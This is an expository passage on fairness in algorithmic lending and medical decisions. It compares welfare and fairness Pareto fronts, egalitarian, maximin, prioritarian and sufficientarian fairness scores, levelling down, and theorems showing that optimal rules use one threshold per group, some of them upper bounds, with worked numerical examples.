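*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* measures a loan decision's effect on the applicant as a change in credit score. It assumes that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, while a refusal has no effect. Borrowers then gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 2/3. The bank loses either 4 or 10 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.8 or 0.909, respectively. The paper applies these numbers to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate repayment rates for black and white borrowers.

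In the paper's model, maximising profit never lowers a group's average score, because the bank is stricter than the applicants' interests require. Requiring equal selection rates can lower it. When the bank lost 4 times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, this requirement made it lend to so many black applicants that their average score fell. Lending to fewer of them would have raised both their average score and the bank's profit from the group, so the rule was not on the Pareto front for these two parties. When the bank lost 10 times as much, none of the fairness criteria caused such a fall. The 75 and 150 points are simple modelling assumptions rather than estimates from borrowers' later scores, so the result shows that the harm is possible, but not how common it is.

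The paper also proposes an alternative that amounts to moving along the front. The bank sets a limit on how much profit it will give up and maximises the disadvantaged group's average score within that limit. The best rule is to lower the group's cut-off until the bank reaches its limit or the group's average score peaks, whichever happens first.

Rolf and her co-authors give each person one score for profit and another for welfare. For the bank, both scores depend on a single probability, but here they need not. The best rule selects everyone whose weighted sum of the two scores is positive. The paper tests this on 39,817 YouTube videos, basing profit on views and welfare, measured as video quality, on the estimated probability that a video promotes a debunked conspiracy theory. Near the rule that maximises engagement, giving up 0.1% of engagement raised average quality by 1.1%. Much further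 along the front, raising quality by 0.3% reduced engagement by 5.2%. The first change therefore gained about 190 times as much quality per unit of engagement lost.

These figures are based on predicted quality. The front had a similar shape on 541 hand-labelled videos, but this is a weak test because the quality model had been trained on the same videos. In another experiment, on which abalones to harvest, Rolf and colleagues found that a model trained on 33 animals still produced a useful front. With only 16, the welfare predictions were so inaccurate that giving welfare any weight reduced welfare.

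### Total welfare is not fairness between groups

Raising the applicants' average utility can widen the gap between groups. Suppose Group A's probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as before, but Group B's from 0 to 0.8. The groups are the same size, and the bank uses the same cut-off for both.

| Rule | Average in Group A | Average in Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.909 | 0.43 | −0.40 | 0.83 |
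| Cut-off at 0.88 | 0.70 | −0.40 | 1.10 |
| Refuse everyone | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

Lowering the cut-off to 0.88 moves the bank along the welfare front, but nobody in Group B gets a loan, so the gap grows and the worse-off group gains nothing. Refusing everyone almost closes the gap but benefits no one. A front that plots the bank's utility against a fairness score can therefore contain quite different rules.

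The first concession may also cost the bank more on a fairness Pareto front. The most creditworthy people in Group B repay with probability 0.8, so the bank expects to lose $1,200 on a $10,000 loan to one of them. The first point of utility for Group B costs the bank about $154, whereas the first point for applicants in general costs almost nothing.

Rolf and colleagues connect the two kinds of front by showing that maximising profit while limiting the difference in selection rates is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of profit and a specially constructed welfare score. This score is positive for members of the disadvantaged group and negative for members of the advantaged group, so a loan to someone in the advantaged group counts as a loss of welfare, however much it helps them. The equivalence is useful for computing the rules, but the constraint still doesn't measure how well applicants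 do.

Hertweck and her co-authors plot a fairness front, which compares the bank's profit with the average utility of whichever sex fares worse, counting only people who would repay. Most of its points lose the bank money, as in the worked example. But because defaulters don't count, its fairest point is where everyone who would repay gets a loan, even if the bank must also lend to many people who can expect to be worse off. The welfare front stops before that, at 0.3125.

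### What fairness between groups costs lenders

Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, measured the profit cost of fairness between loan applicants under 25 and older ones. They used seven datasets of between 1,000 and 307,511 applicants to test eight methods for making credit models fairer. They measured unfairness as the average gap between the two age groups in two error rates: how often would-be defaulters get a loan and how often would-be repayers are refused one. Bringing this gap below 0.2 cost an average of 4.91% of profit, and closing it completely cost more than 35%.

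This resembles the pattern in which the decision maker gives up little for the first improvement in fairness, but a gap of 0.2 still leaves the error rates 20 percentage points apart on average. One method, which penalises a model during training for relying on age group, cost 4% of profit and reduced the gap by 9%. Another, which changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, cost 31% of profit and reduced the gap by 75%. The fronts contain only the results of these methods, so a better rule might achieve the same fairness with a smaller loss of profit.

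The paper's profit formula also counts missed interest twice, a mistake Elkan warned against. It credits the lender with the interest from good borrowers it accepts and charges it the same interest for good borrowers it refuses. With the paper's average figures for interest and losses, this double counting lowers the lender's break-even probability from about 51% to 34%. The profit percentages are therefore a rough guide to what a real lender would lose.

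More recent work doesn't provide a better figure. Bansal (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, simulated borrowers and found that requiring equal true positive rates usually costs a lender less than requiring equal selection rates. This result depends on the repayment rates assumed in the simulation.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) used real mortgage data and measured fairness differently, by how much rejected applicants would have to change, for example in their income or debts, to be approved. Rejected women had to change more than rejected men, even when the model met the usual parity criteria. Penalising this difference during training cut it by more than half, with only modest changes in predictive performance. A version that also modelled how a change in one financial feature affects others cut it by more than 90%, but increased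 the lender's expected losses. Risk-adjusted return on capital fell in both cases but remained positive. These results can't be compared directly with the 4.91% or placed on the welfare front, because they measure the effort of getting a loan and not the loan's effect on the borrower.

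## Turning applicants' utilities into a fairness score

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* builds a fairness score from the applicants' utility matrix and three choices: which groups to compare, which of their members have equal moral claims, and what counts as a just distribution between the groups. An analyst averages the utility v over the people compared in each group, then combines the averages into a score. People who agree on the matrix can still disagree about whether a bank's rule is fair if they make any of the three choices differently.

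### Which groups to compare

Hertweck and colleagues compare only "relevant groups", meaning groups in which membership plausibly causes inequality in the prediction or the outcome. The influence can be indirect. For example, being a woman in a sexist society may lower a person's income and so her chance of repaying a loan. In their lending example, representatives of the applicants decide to compare women and men because they agree that sex gives people unjustly unequal chances in life.

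Critics of group comparisons object that a bank can pass such a test by changing who gets loans within each group. Suppose equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men apply, and the bank lends only to the black women and white men, approving all of them. Half the women, half the men and half the applicants of each race get a loan, so comparing by sex or by race shows no disparity. Hertweck and her co-authors would also compare each combination of race and sex, which reveals the disparity. They don't go as far as multicalibration, which checks every subgroup a computer can efficiently identify, because they think inequalities among huge numbers of tiny groups are hard to judge morally.

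Members of one group may also do worse by coincidence, not because they belong to it. Requiring a plausible causal link makes this less likely but, as the authors concede, doesn't rule it out. They call their solution pragmatic, and it requires less knowledge than the alternatives. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar any two applicants are, and counterfactual fairness requires a model of how sex or race influences decisions and outcomes. But with this approach stakeholders will usually compare only a few groups, so a bank could still treat people unfairly within a group that nobody thought to divide.

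### Whose claims count

The claim differentiator is the feature that determines which members of the groups have equal moral claims to utility. Possible grounds for different claims include need, merit and responsibility for one's own choices. In the lending example, the representatives decide that only people who would repay have a claim to benefit.

This choice can determine whether a decision rule is judged fair. Suppose the bank uses the 80% threshold from the earlier example, with 100 applicants from each group. In Group A, 60 borrowers repaid and 10 defaulted, and the bank refused 20 people who would have repaid. With Hertweck and colleagues' values, Group A's average utility is (60 × 10 − 10 × 5 − 20 × 1) / 100 = 5.30. The other averages are calculated the same way from the earlier table of counts.

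| People compared | Average in Group A | Average in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5.30 | 2.60 |
| Those who would repay | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Those who would default | −2.50 | −0.50 |
| Those who got a loan | 7.86 | 7.50 |

The rule favours Group A if all applicants have an equal claim, and treats the groups equally if only those who would repay have one. Among applicants who would default, those in Group A do worse because the bank gives more of them loans they can't repay.

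Hertweck and her co-authors treat the choice of a just distribution as separate from the question of who has equal claims, because equal claims don't automatically call for equal utility. People who have contributed equally ideally deserve the same. But if the only way to make them equal is to make some worse off and nobody better off, one can reasonably prefer to improve the position of the worst-off among them.

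### Four patterns of justice

A pattern of justice describes how utility should be distributed between the groups, and the framework includes four patterns from political philosophy. Let V_A = 5.30 and V_B = 2.60 be the average utilities of all applicants in groups A and B.

Egalitarianism calls for equality, so its score is the gap between the averages, and a smaller gap is fairer:

egalitarian score = |V_A − V_B| = 2.70.

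Maximin, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, ranks rules by how well the worse-off group does:

maximin score = min(V_A, V_B) = 2.60.

Prioritarianism counts both groups but gives the worse-off group a weight k greater than 1. With k = 2,

prioritarian score = k × min(V_A, V_B) + max(V_A, V_B) = 2 × 2.60 + 5.30 = 10.50.

Sufficientarianism requires each group to reach a minimum t, and tolerates any inequality above it:

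V_A ≥ t and V_B ≥ t.

If t = 3, Group B falls short. The paper treats reaching t as a condition that a rule either meets or fails. An analyst who needs a number to plot could add up the groups' shortfalls, which total 0.40 here.

The patterns can rank the same rules in opposite orders. The table adds the bank's 50% threshold from the earlier example and a rule that refuses everybody.

| Rule | V_A | V_B | Egalitarian (lower is fairer) | Maximin (higher) | Prioritarian, k = 2 (higher) | Shortfall from t = 3 (lower) |
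|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% threshold | 5.30 | 2.60 | 2.70 | 2.60 | 10.50 | 0.40 |
| 50% threshold | 6.98 | 3.06 | 3.92 | 3.06 | 13.10 | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −2.00 | 7.20 |

Lowering the threshold to 50% raises both groups' averages but helps Group A more, so the gap widens. The other three scores improve. Refusing everyone gives the best egalitarian score and the worst score on every other pattern.

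Maximin is the extreme case of prioritarianism, in which k is infinitely large. With k = 2, a rule that lowers the worse-off group's utility by 0.1 points is still an improvement if it raises the other group's by more than 0.2. Under maximin, no gain to the better-off group can make up for the loss. If k were 1 and the groups were the same size, the prioritarian score would rank rules by the applicants' overall average, as on the welfare front.

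The paper also mentions the ratio of the two averages as a possible measure of inequality, but a ratio depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. Under the 80% rule, Group A's average is 2.04 times Group B's. Adding 10 to every entry of the matrix would cut the ratio to 1.21 but leave the difference between the averages at 2.70.

Other researchers have also defined fairness through group welfare. Before this framework appeared, Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019) proposed in *Protecting the Protected Group* that the groups' welfare be made equal, and found that the best classifier meeting this requirement has a simple threshold structure. Gupta and colleagues assign the fairness score to a third party, a regulator or "social planner", whose utility depends on the groups' averages. This makes it clearer that the score is somebody's view of justice, not a further benefit to the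 applicants.

### Familiar rates as special cases

The usual parity criteria all follow the egalitarian pattern. They differ in which people are compared and in the utility matrix. Matrices of ones and zeros exactly reproduce the rates used in these criteria.

| Rate | People compared | Matrix entries |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all applicants | v11 = v10 = 1, v01 = v00 = 0 |
| True positive rate | those who would repay | v11 = 1, v01 = 0 |
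| False positive rate | those who would default | v10 = 1, v00 = 0 |
| Positive predictive value | those who got a loan | v11 = 1, v10 = 0 |

For the true positive rate, each person who would repay has a utility of 1 with a loan and 0 without one, so their average utility is the share of them who get a loan. (*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* at one point sets both utilities to 1. This must be a misprint, since a loan would then make no difference to the people being compared.) For the positive predictive value, borrowers have a utility of 1 if they repay and 0 if they default, so their average utility is the share who repay.

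Putting the criteria in this form reveals their moral assumptions. A bank that equalises true positive rates for men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to both, that defaulters have no claim to consideration, and that equality is desirable even if it leaves both groups worse off. The paper points out that all three assumptions are open to dispute. For instance, a loan may benefit someone who can't repay it, and it may be wrong to ignore what a default does to the borrower.

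Parity in predictive value rests on the stranger assumption that only people who received a loan have a claim. If the bank lent to 6 members of Group B instead of 36, and 5 of the 6 repaid, the group's predictive value would still be 83%. The 30 people who would no longer receive loans would not affect the score.

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making*, conclude that no standard criterion is appropriate in every context and that in some contexts none is. Their example of the latter is the cancer drug with severe side effects, because none of the standard rates gives the right relative weights to treatment and its consequences.

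### When the constants drop out

The entries of the matrix are constants that somebody has to choose, and the choice may be contentious. In some comparisons it makes no difference. Suppose the analyst compares only people who would repay. A share TPR of them get a loan, worth v11 each, and the rest get v01. Their average is

V = v01 + (v11 − v01) × TPR.

The entries for defaulters, v10 and v00, don't appear. If both groups have the same matrix and v11 is greater than v01, the scores become

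egalitarian score = (v11 − v01) × |TPR_A − TPR_B|

maximin score = v01 + (v11 − v01) × min(TPR_A, TPR_B).

Changing the constants stretches or shifts the scale but never reverses the order of two rules, so the same rules lie on the Pareto front whatever the constants are. This is also true of the prioritarian score. Under sufficientarianism, the constants matter only together with the minimum t, because a group reaches t when its true positive rate is at least (t − v01)/(v11 − v01). With t = 7 and the values above, the required rate is 73%. If being refused were worth −3 instead of −1, it would be 77%.

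Hertweck and colleagues' lending example is a case of this kind, since it applies maximin to people who would repay. The −5 for a default therefore has no effect, and changing it to −500 would not move any point on their plot. The constants +10 and −1 only rescale the lower true positive rate, so that 75% becomes 7.25. If stakeholders debated how much harm a default does, their conclusion would not change the fairness score.

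The same thing happens whenever everyone compared has the same Y or the same D, because the average then depends on two entries and one rate. When the analyst compares whole groups, all four entries can matter. If a share r of a group would repay, and a share FPR of its would-be defaulters get a loan, then

V = r × [v01 + (v11 − v01) × TPR] + (1 − r) × [v00 + (v10 − v00) × FPR].

Now the harm of a default affects which rule is fairer. In the example, lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% gives loans to 6 more people in Group B who repay and 4 more who default. Each of the 6 gains 11 points and each of the 4 loses 5, so the group gains 46 points. If a default were worth −20, the group would instead lose 14 points, and its average would fall from 1.70 to 1.56. Group B is worse off than Group A in either case, so its average is the maximin score. The 50% rule is fairer if a default is worth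 more than −16.5. Below that, the 80% rule is both fairer and more profitable, so the 50% rule can't be on the front.

When the groups have separate matrices, the constants matter even among repayers. In the earlier example, 75% of the men who would repay get a loan, and their average utility is 7.25. If a repaid loan is worth 20 to women and a refusal −1, women reach the same average when only 39% of those who would repay get a loan. If a repaid loan is worth 10 to women, as it is to men, but a refusal is worth −10, 86% must get one. Both matrices make a loan, compared with a refusal, worth about twice as much to a woman as to a man. Yet equal averages require a smaller share of repayers to get loans among women than among men under the first matrix, and a larger share under the second. An analyst who wants women's greater need to count in their favour therefore has to record it as harm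 from being refused.

### Equality at everyone's expense

The oldest objection to egalitarianism, levelling down, is that a policy can make two groups equal by taking from the better-off group and giving nothing to the other, or by making both worse off. Refusing every loan does this in the table above. Equalising treatment rates in the cancer example could also harm both groups. The hospital might treat a minority patient with a 40% chance of avoiding side effects and stop treating a majority patient with a 60% chance, and each would lose an expected 0.08 years of healthy life.

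Hu and Chen showed that ordinary methods for training fair classifiers can have such effects. They studied a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes of people with a straight boundary, and limited the covariance between people's group and their position relative to the boundary. They then tracked each person's classification as they tightened the limit. Over some ranges nobody's classification changed, so the model fitted the data less well without benefiting either group. At certain points, somebody lost a favourable classification without anyone else gaining one. On the Adult dataset, which contains American census records, some stricter limits left both women and men with fewer favourable classifications than looser ones did. Hu and Chen conclude that a decision maker who always prefers the "fairer" classifier violates the Pareto principle, under which an option everyone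 prefers should be chosen.

The result proves that this can happen, but not that it usually does. The limit on covariance is only a stand-in for parity, chosen because it is easy to compute. Hu and Chen also count every favourable classification as a benefit, although the weakest loan applicants can expect to be better off if refused. But the objection doesn't depend on this result alone. Baumann also reports cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off, and Wilms and Heitz found that levelling down can even lead a bank to prefer weaker applicants to stronger ones from the same group.

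One reply is that the framework allows patterns other than egalitarianism. Taking utility from the better-off group doesn't improve a maximin score unless it helps the worse-off group, and it never improves a prioritarian or sufficientarian score by itself. Another option is to require equality only if no group ends up with less utility than it would have without a fairness requirement.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, propose "levelling up" through minimum rates. For example, every group must reach a certain selection rate, and lowering the rate of a group already above that minimum doesn't help meet the requirement. On the Adult dataset, they traded off accuracy against the lowest group selection rate and reached equal selection rates without levelling down. A minimum selection rate would still protect borrowers poorly, because a bank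 could meet it with loans they can't repay. A minimum average utility would avoid this.

### Whether welfare is all that matters

Welfarism is the view that only people's welfare counts when we judge a state of affairs. Amartya Sen criticised it as too subjective and proposed looking instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Hertweck and colleagues accept that their framework is welfarist, but they don't define utility as only pleasure or satisfied preferences. Stakeholders can include freedom and autonomy in the utilities if they agree on how to measure them. Philosophers disagree about whether this is enough. Sen held that no welfarist framework can capture the value of a person's agency, while James Griffin regarded agency as part of well-being.

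The form of the matrix limits this reply. Its entries depend only on D and Y, so two women who would have repaid a loan both get −1, even if the bank refused one because of her sex and the other because of her debts. A stakeholder who thinks the first refusal is worse cannot express that in the matrix.

The authors say that their framework isn't compatible with Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, and they offer no reply to it. Nozick held that a distribution is just if people acquired what they have, and passed it on, by just means. On this view, a bank that lends its own money on terms both sides freely accept does no injustice, whatever the average utilities of women and men are.

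### From group averages to individuals

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, three of the original authors, later revised the pattern step in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024). They observe that theories of distributive justice mostly concern individuals, whereas fairness scores compare groups. They call it naive to take a principle about individuals and replace each person's utility with a group's average.

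An example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt shows the difficulty. Ten people need 5 units of food each to survive, but there are only 40 units. Equal shares of 4 would kill everyone, while giving 5 units each to eight people would save those eight. The average is 4 either way, so a minimum that applies to the average can't distinguish the two outcomes.

Comparing averages can even misidentify which group is worse off. Suppose 95% of one group have 5.1 units each and the rest have none, while 95% of another group have 4.9 units each and the rest have 10. The first group's average is 4.85, below the minimum, and the second group's is 5.16, above it. Judged by its average, the second group has enough, although 95% of its members fall below the minimum and starve. Maximin has a similar problem when applied to group averages. The worst-off individuals may belong to the group with the higher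 average, and maximising the other group's average would not help them.

The paper proposes two tests. The first measures how far the distribution among individuals departs from the chosen ideal. Since no real system achieves the ideal, the second checks whether the departures fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The paper calls this uneven burden structural injustice, and argues that it is what group fairness criteria really measure.

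| Ideal | Test among individuals | Test between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | low variance in utility | equal averages |
| Sufficientarian | a large share of people above the minimum | equal shares above the minimum |
| Maximin | high average among the worst-off 5% | equal chances of being in the worst-off 5%, or equal averages for each group's worst-off 5% |

A decision maker can pass either test and fail the other. If a bank decided each loan by coin toss, people able to repay would do equally well on average in every group, but individuals among them would get very different outcomes. If a teacher gave every member of a small group a C instead of the B they deserved, the variance in grades would be low, but all the harm would fall on that group.

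For egalitarianism, the comparison between groups is the same as before. Sufficientarianism can reverse which group counts as disadvantaged under the bank's 80% rule. If the minimum is just below 0, only people whom the decision makes worse off fall below it. In that case, 70% of Group A and 84% of Group B are above the minimum, so Group A is disadvantaged despite having twice Group B's average utility. These shares equal the accuracy of the bank's decisions in each group, since the people above the minimum are the borrowers who repay and the refused applicants who would have defaulted. If the minimum is 5, only borrowers who repay are above it, and the shares become 60% and 30%. The shares depend only on whether each constant is above or below the minimum, not on its exact size.

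The individual version of maximin can favour refusing every applicant, which is awkward for lenders. Under the 80% rule, 16 of the 200 applicants default and end up at −5, so the average among the worst-off 5% is −5. Refusing everybody would raise it to −1. Maximin favours more loans if the analyst instead uses each person's expected utility before anyone knows who will repay. A borrower with an 80% chance of repaying then stands at +7, and the worst-off are people just below the threshold whom the bank has refused.

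Hertweck, Heitz and Loi acknowledge that levelling down remains possible, because a bank could equalise the share of each group above a minimum by lowering both shares. They suggest combining their tests with Mittelstadt and colleagues' approach, for example by requiring at least 90% of each group to reach the minimum. They also note that Rawls described maximin in terms of the average expectations of social classes, so the original use of group averages has some basis in his work.

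The revision turns one fairness score into two, which may conflict with each other and with the bank's profit. The authors suggest either plotting a Pareto front between the two scores or choosing the most just distribution that satisfies a constraint of equality between groups. Gupta and colleagues still compute the planner's utility from the groups' averages alone, so a rule that helps half of a group and harms the other half can get the same score as one that affects none of its members.

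## Which decision rules lie on the front

Almost none of the rules a bank could use to decide on loans, such as deciding by income, by lottery or with a neural network that nobody can interpret, lie on the Pareto front of profit and fairness. Wilms and Heitz prove that, if the decision maker can use a separate rule for each group, every Pareto-optimal rule sets one cut-off in the success probability p for each group and involves no randomness. Surprisingly, the cut-off can be an upper bound, in which case the decision maker approves everyone in the group below it and refuses the people most likely to succeed.

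### What the theorem covers

The theorem still requires the decision maker to prefer a grant at p = 1 and a refusal at p = 0. The subjects' utility matrix can contain any numbers, as long as everyone in a group has the same matrix. The fairness score can be any function of the groups' average utilities, and the analyst can average over all members or only those with the same Y or the same D. Egalitarian, maximin and prioritarian scores all qualify, as do the usual parity criteria.

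The theorem applies to one score at a time, so it doesn't cover equalized odds, which compares two rates at once. It also doesn't cover utilities that differ from person to person. If two applicants have the same p but one needs the loan much more, the best rule may lend only to her, which no cut-off in p can do.

The claim that nothing is left to chance holds when p varies continuously. Favier and Calders (2024) point out in *Cherry on the Cake* that real records often contain only a limited number of attribute combinations, so many people share the same p. In their example, half the population has a p of 0.9 and the other half has a p of 0.3. A decision maker who wants to grant to 70% of these people has to pick some of those at 0.3, by lot or on some other basis.

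The converse of the theorem is false, because most pairs of cut-offs are not on the front. For example, a bank that lends only to people above 0.99 in one group and to everyone in the other will usually do badly on both scales.

### Exchanging people between bins

To prove the theorem, Wilms and Heitz sort a group's members into narrow bins by p and describe a rule by the share of each bin that gets a grant. They take a rule that is not a threshold rule and change the shares in two bins at once, so that the group's average utility stays the same while the decision maker's rises.

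In their numerical example, the decision maker gets 1 from a grant to someone who succeeds, −0.5 from a grant to someone who fails, and 0 from a refusal. The subject gets 1, −1 and 0, which matches the rescaled matrix for the cancer patients, so we can treat the decision maker as a hospital. If treatment succeeds with probability p, the hospital's expected gain from treating a patient is 1.5p − 0.5 and the patient's is 2p − 1. The hospital breaks even at p = 1/3 and the patient at p = 1/2.

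| Success probability p | Hospital's gain from treating | Patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | +0.10 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | +0.40 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | +0.85 | +0.8 |

Suppose the hospital treats one patient at 0.9 and refuses four at 0.6. If it instead treated the four and refused the one, the patients' total gain would stay at 0.8, but the hospital's would rise from 0.85 to 1.6. Among patients above 0.5, the hospital gains more from the same total patient benefit when it treats those with a lower p. Below 0.5, it gains more by treating those with a higher p. For example, it can stop treating one patient at 0.2 and treat three at 0.4, which leaves the patients' total unchanged and raises the hospital's by 0.5.

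The hospital can also treat additional patients from both sides of 0.5 together. If it treats one more at 0.4 and one more at 0.6, patients are no better or worse off in total, and the hospital gains 0.5. It can continue until it treats everyone on one side of 0.5. If it treats everyone above 0.5, the other swaps leave it treating those below who are closest to 0.5, so the result is a lower-bound threshold rule. If it treats everyone below 0.5, it adds those just above, and the result is an upper-bound threshold rule.

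Other matrices need different swaps. The paper works through eight cases, and each leads to one of the two kinds of threshold. The last step considers the groups together. If one group's rule is not a threshold, the decision maker can replace it with the threshold rule that gives the group the same average. The decision maker gains, and the fairness score stays the same because it depends only on the averages, so the original rule was not on the front. The argument does not depend on what the score rewards, so it covers many scores.

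The eight cases leave out the possibility that both parties break even at the same probability, as the hospital and the cancer patients did in an earlier example. One party's gain is then a fixed multiple of the other's, so swaps that leave the patients' average unchanged gain the hospital nothing. A threshold rule is still among the best, but other rules tie with it, so the phrase "every Pareto-optimal rule" is slightly too strong.

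### A shorter route

The multiplier λ from the welfare front gives the same result more quickly. Suppose the decision maker has to give a group a certain average utility. The best way to do so is to maximise U + λV for some λ, which is positive if the group's average has to rise above what the decision maker would choose and negative if it has to fall. With subscripts for the two matrices, the net value of a grant is

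(α_u p + β_u) + λ(α_v p + β_v) = (α_u + λα_v)p + (β_u + λβ_v).

This is a straight line in p, so it changes sign at most once. The decision maker should grant wherever it is positive. The best rule therefore sets a lower bound on p if the line rises through zero, and an upper bound if it falls through zero. If the line doesn't cross zero between 0 and 1, the decision maker grants to everyone or to no one.

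An upper bound requires the line to be positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1. The decision maker's part is negative at 0 and positive at 1, so the subjects' part must have the opposite sign at each end and be large enough to outweigh it. This can happen only if a grant harms subjects at one end and helps them at the other, so their break-even probability must lie between 0 and 1. Wilms and Heitz reach the same condition through their cases.

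The common parity criteria don't meet this condition. For equal selection rates, each grant counts as 1 whatever the person's p. For equal true positive rates, a grant counts in proportion to p, which is zero at p = 0, and for equal false positive rates, in proportion to 1 − p, which is zero at p = 1. The subjects' part can't reverse the decision maker's preference at both ends in any of these cases, so only lower bounds on p can lie on the front.

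### The earlier threshold theorems

Hardt and colleagues had already shown that the best rule under equal opportunity uses one deterministic cut-off per group, while equalized odds may require a lottery among people between two cut-offs. They also proved that the best rule can be built from an ordinary estimate of p and the person's group, so nobody has to retrain the model for fairness. If losses lie between 0 and 1, an imperfect estimate increases the loss by at most about 2.8 times the largest difference between the distributions of the estimated and ideal scores, measured within each group and outcome.

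Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that lower-bound thresholds are optimal under each of three constraints: equal selection rates, equal false positive rates, and equal selection rates among people with the same legitimate risk factors, such as prior convictions. Here D = 1 means detention before trial, so judges detain everyone above a cut-off in risk. They estimated the effects of these constraints using data on 3,377 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with 30% of them detained. A single cut-off detained 40% of black and 18% of white defendants. Using separate cut-offs to equalise detention rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of those detained would have gone free under the single cut-off. Equalising false positive rates raised violent crime by an estimated 7%.

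The earlier theorems go a little beyond full parity, although Wilms and Heitz describe them as limited to it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that thresholds remain optimal if the false positive rates may differ by a fixed amount. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, also found that when fairness is traded off against another quantity, the best classifier is a threshold on p with a cut-off that varies from case to case. The 2026 theorem adds the subjects' own utility matrix, scores that don't aim at equality, and upper bounds for whole groups of scores.

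Baumann, Hannák and Heitz introduced upper bounds four years earlier in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022). They studied equal positive predictive values and found that the type of bound depends on the group's base rate, the share of its members who would succeed. The best rule has a lower bound if the required predictive value is above the base rate and an upper bound if it is below.

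Suppose repayment probabilities in a group range evenly from 0.6 to 1, so the base rate is 80%, and the law requires a predictive value of exactly 70%. Lending to everyone gives 80%, and rejecting the applicants least likely to repay only raises that figure, so the bank has to reject those most likely to repay. Its expected profit per loan depends only on the predictive value, so if loans are profitable at 70%, the bank wants to make as many as possible. It makes the most loans by lending to everyone between 0.6 and 0.8, which is half the group.

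### Refusing the patients most likely to benefit

In Wilms and Heitz's example, two equally large groups of patients have different distributions of p, with an average of 0.45 in Group 0 and 0.625 in Group 1. The fairness score is the egalitarian gap. If the hospital considers only its own utility, it treats every patient whose p is above 1/3, and Group 1 does better. To narrow the gap, the hospital can raise Group 0's average utility, lower Group 1's, or do both.

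For Group 1, whose average has to fall, the net value of treating someone is

(1.5p − 0.5) − λ(2p − 1) = (1.5 − 2λ)p − (0.5 − λ),

where λ is now the weight on lowering the average. As λ rises from 0 to 0.5, the lower cut-off falls from 1/3 to 0. Between 0.5 and 1 the hospital treats everyone. Beyond 1 the line is positive at p = 0 and negative at p = 1, and an upper cut-off of (λ − 0.5)/(2λ − 1.5) falls from 1 towards 0.5. For Group 0, whose average has to rise, the same weight gives a lower cut-off of (0.5 + λ)/(1.5 + 2λ). Calculating with the paper's two distributions gives these points on the front:

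| Weight λ | Group 0: treat | Group 1: treat | Gap | Hospital's utility per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.33 | above 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | above 0.40 | everyone | 0.20 | 0.316 |
| 1 | above 0.43 | everyone | 0.18 | 0.312 |
| 1.1 | above 0.43 | below 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.284 |
| 1.3 | above 0.44 | below 0.73 | 0 | 0.206 |

The first steps reduce the hospital's utility only slightly, but they are already strange. The hospital treats Group 1 patients with a p below 1/3, whom neither party would want it to treat, because harming them lowers the group's average. Once it treats everyone in Group 1, it can lower the average further only by refusing patients who would benefit, and it starts with those who would benefit most.

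When the gap is zero, the hospital refuses 29% of Group 1, all with a p above 0.73. It treats the 23% whose p is below 0.5, who can expect to be worse off for it. Both groups now average 0.07, up from 0.01 for Group 0 and down from 0.27 for Group 1.

Wilms and Heitz found by computer search that upper bounds for Group 1 make up the front wherever the gap is below 0.18, which agrees with the table. The switch from lower to upper bounds is continuous, because treating everyone above 0 and treating everyone below 1 are the same rule. They also report that the hospital would do much worse at a gap of zero if it could use only lower bounds. By the same calculation, it would then treat only the 9% of Group 1 patients above about 0.84, and its utility would fall from 0.206 to 0.129. Two earlier methods search only among lower bounds and would have missed most of this front.

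### Whether a maximin score can do the same

Lowering a group's average never improves a maximin score, so λ in the formula is never negative. If the subjects' benefit from a grant rises with p, α_v is positive and so is the slope α_u + λα_v, which means upper bounds can't occur. The same reasoning applies to prioritarian scores and the shortfall from a minimum.

In the hospital example, maximin only affects Group 0, which is worse off. The hospital raises that group's cut-off from 1/3 towards 0.5 and leaves Group 1's at 1/3. The fairest rule compares with the zero-gap rule as follows:

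| Rule | Average in Group 0 | Average in Group 1 | Hospital's utility per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest under maximin | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.297 |
| Zero gap at lowest cost | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.206 |

Both groups and the hospital do better under the first rule, so the second is a case of levelling down.

Maximin can still produce an upper bound if the benefit falls as p rises. Suppose a place on a training course is worth 1 to people who would do poorly on it, because they learn something they badly need, and −1 to people who would do well, because they could have started work instead. The organiser is paid for good results, so it has the hospital's matrix. If it must provide enough benefit to the worse-off group, it will give the places to people with a low p. This is hardly objectionable, because they are the ones who gain from the course.

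Egalitarian scores don't always lead to upper bounds in practice. The hospital wants to treat more people than can expect to benefit, whereas the bank in the lending example wants to lend to fewer. If the bank has to lower a group's average, its cut-off first rises from 0.909 to 1. On $10,000 loans, the cut-off reaches 1 when lowering the average by one more point is worth $91. Between $91 and $2,000 a point, the bank refuses everybody in the group. It would lend to the applicants least likely to repay only above $2,000 a point.

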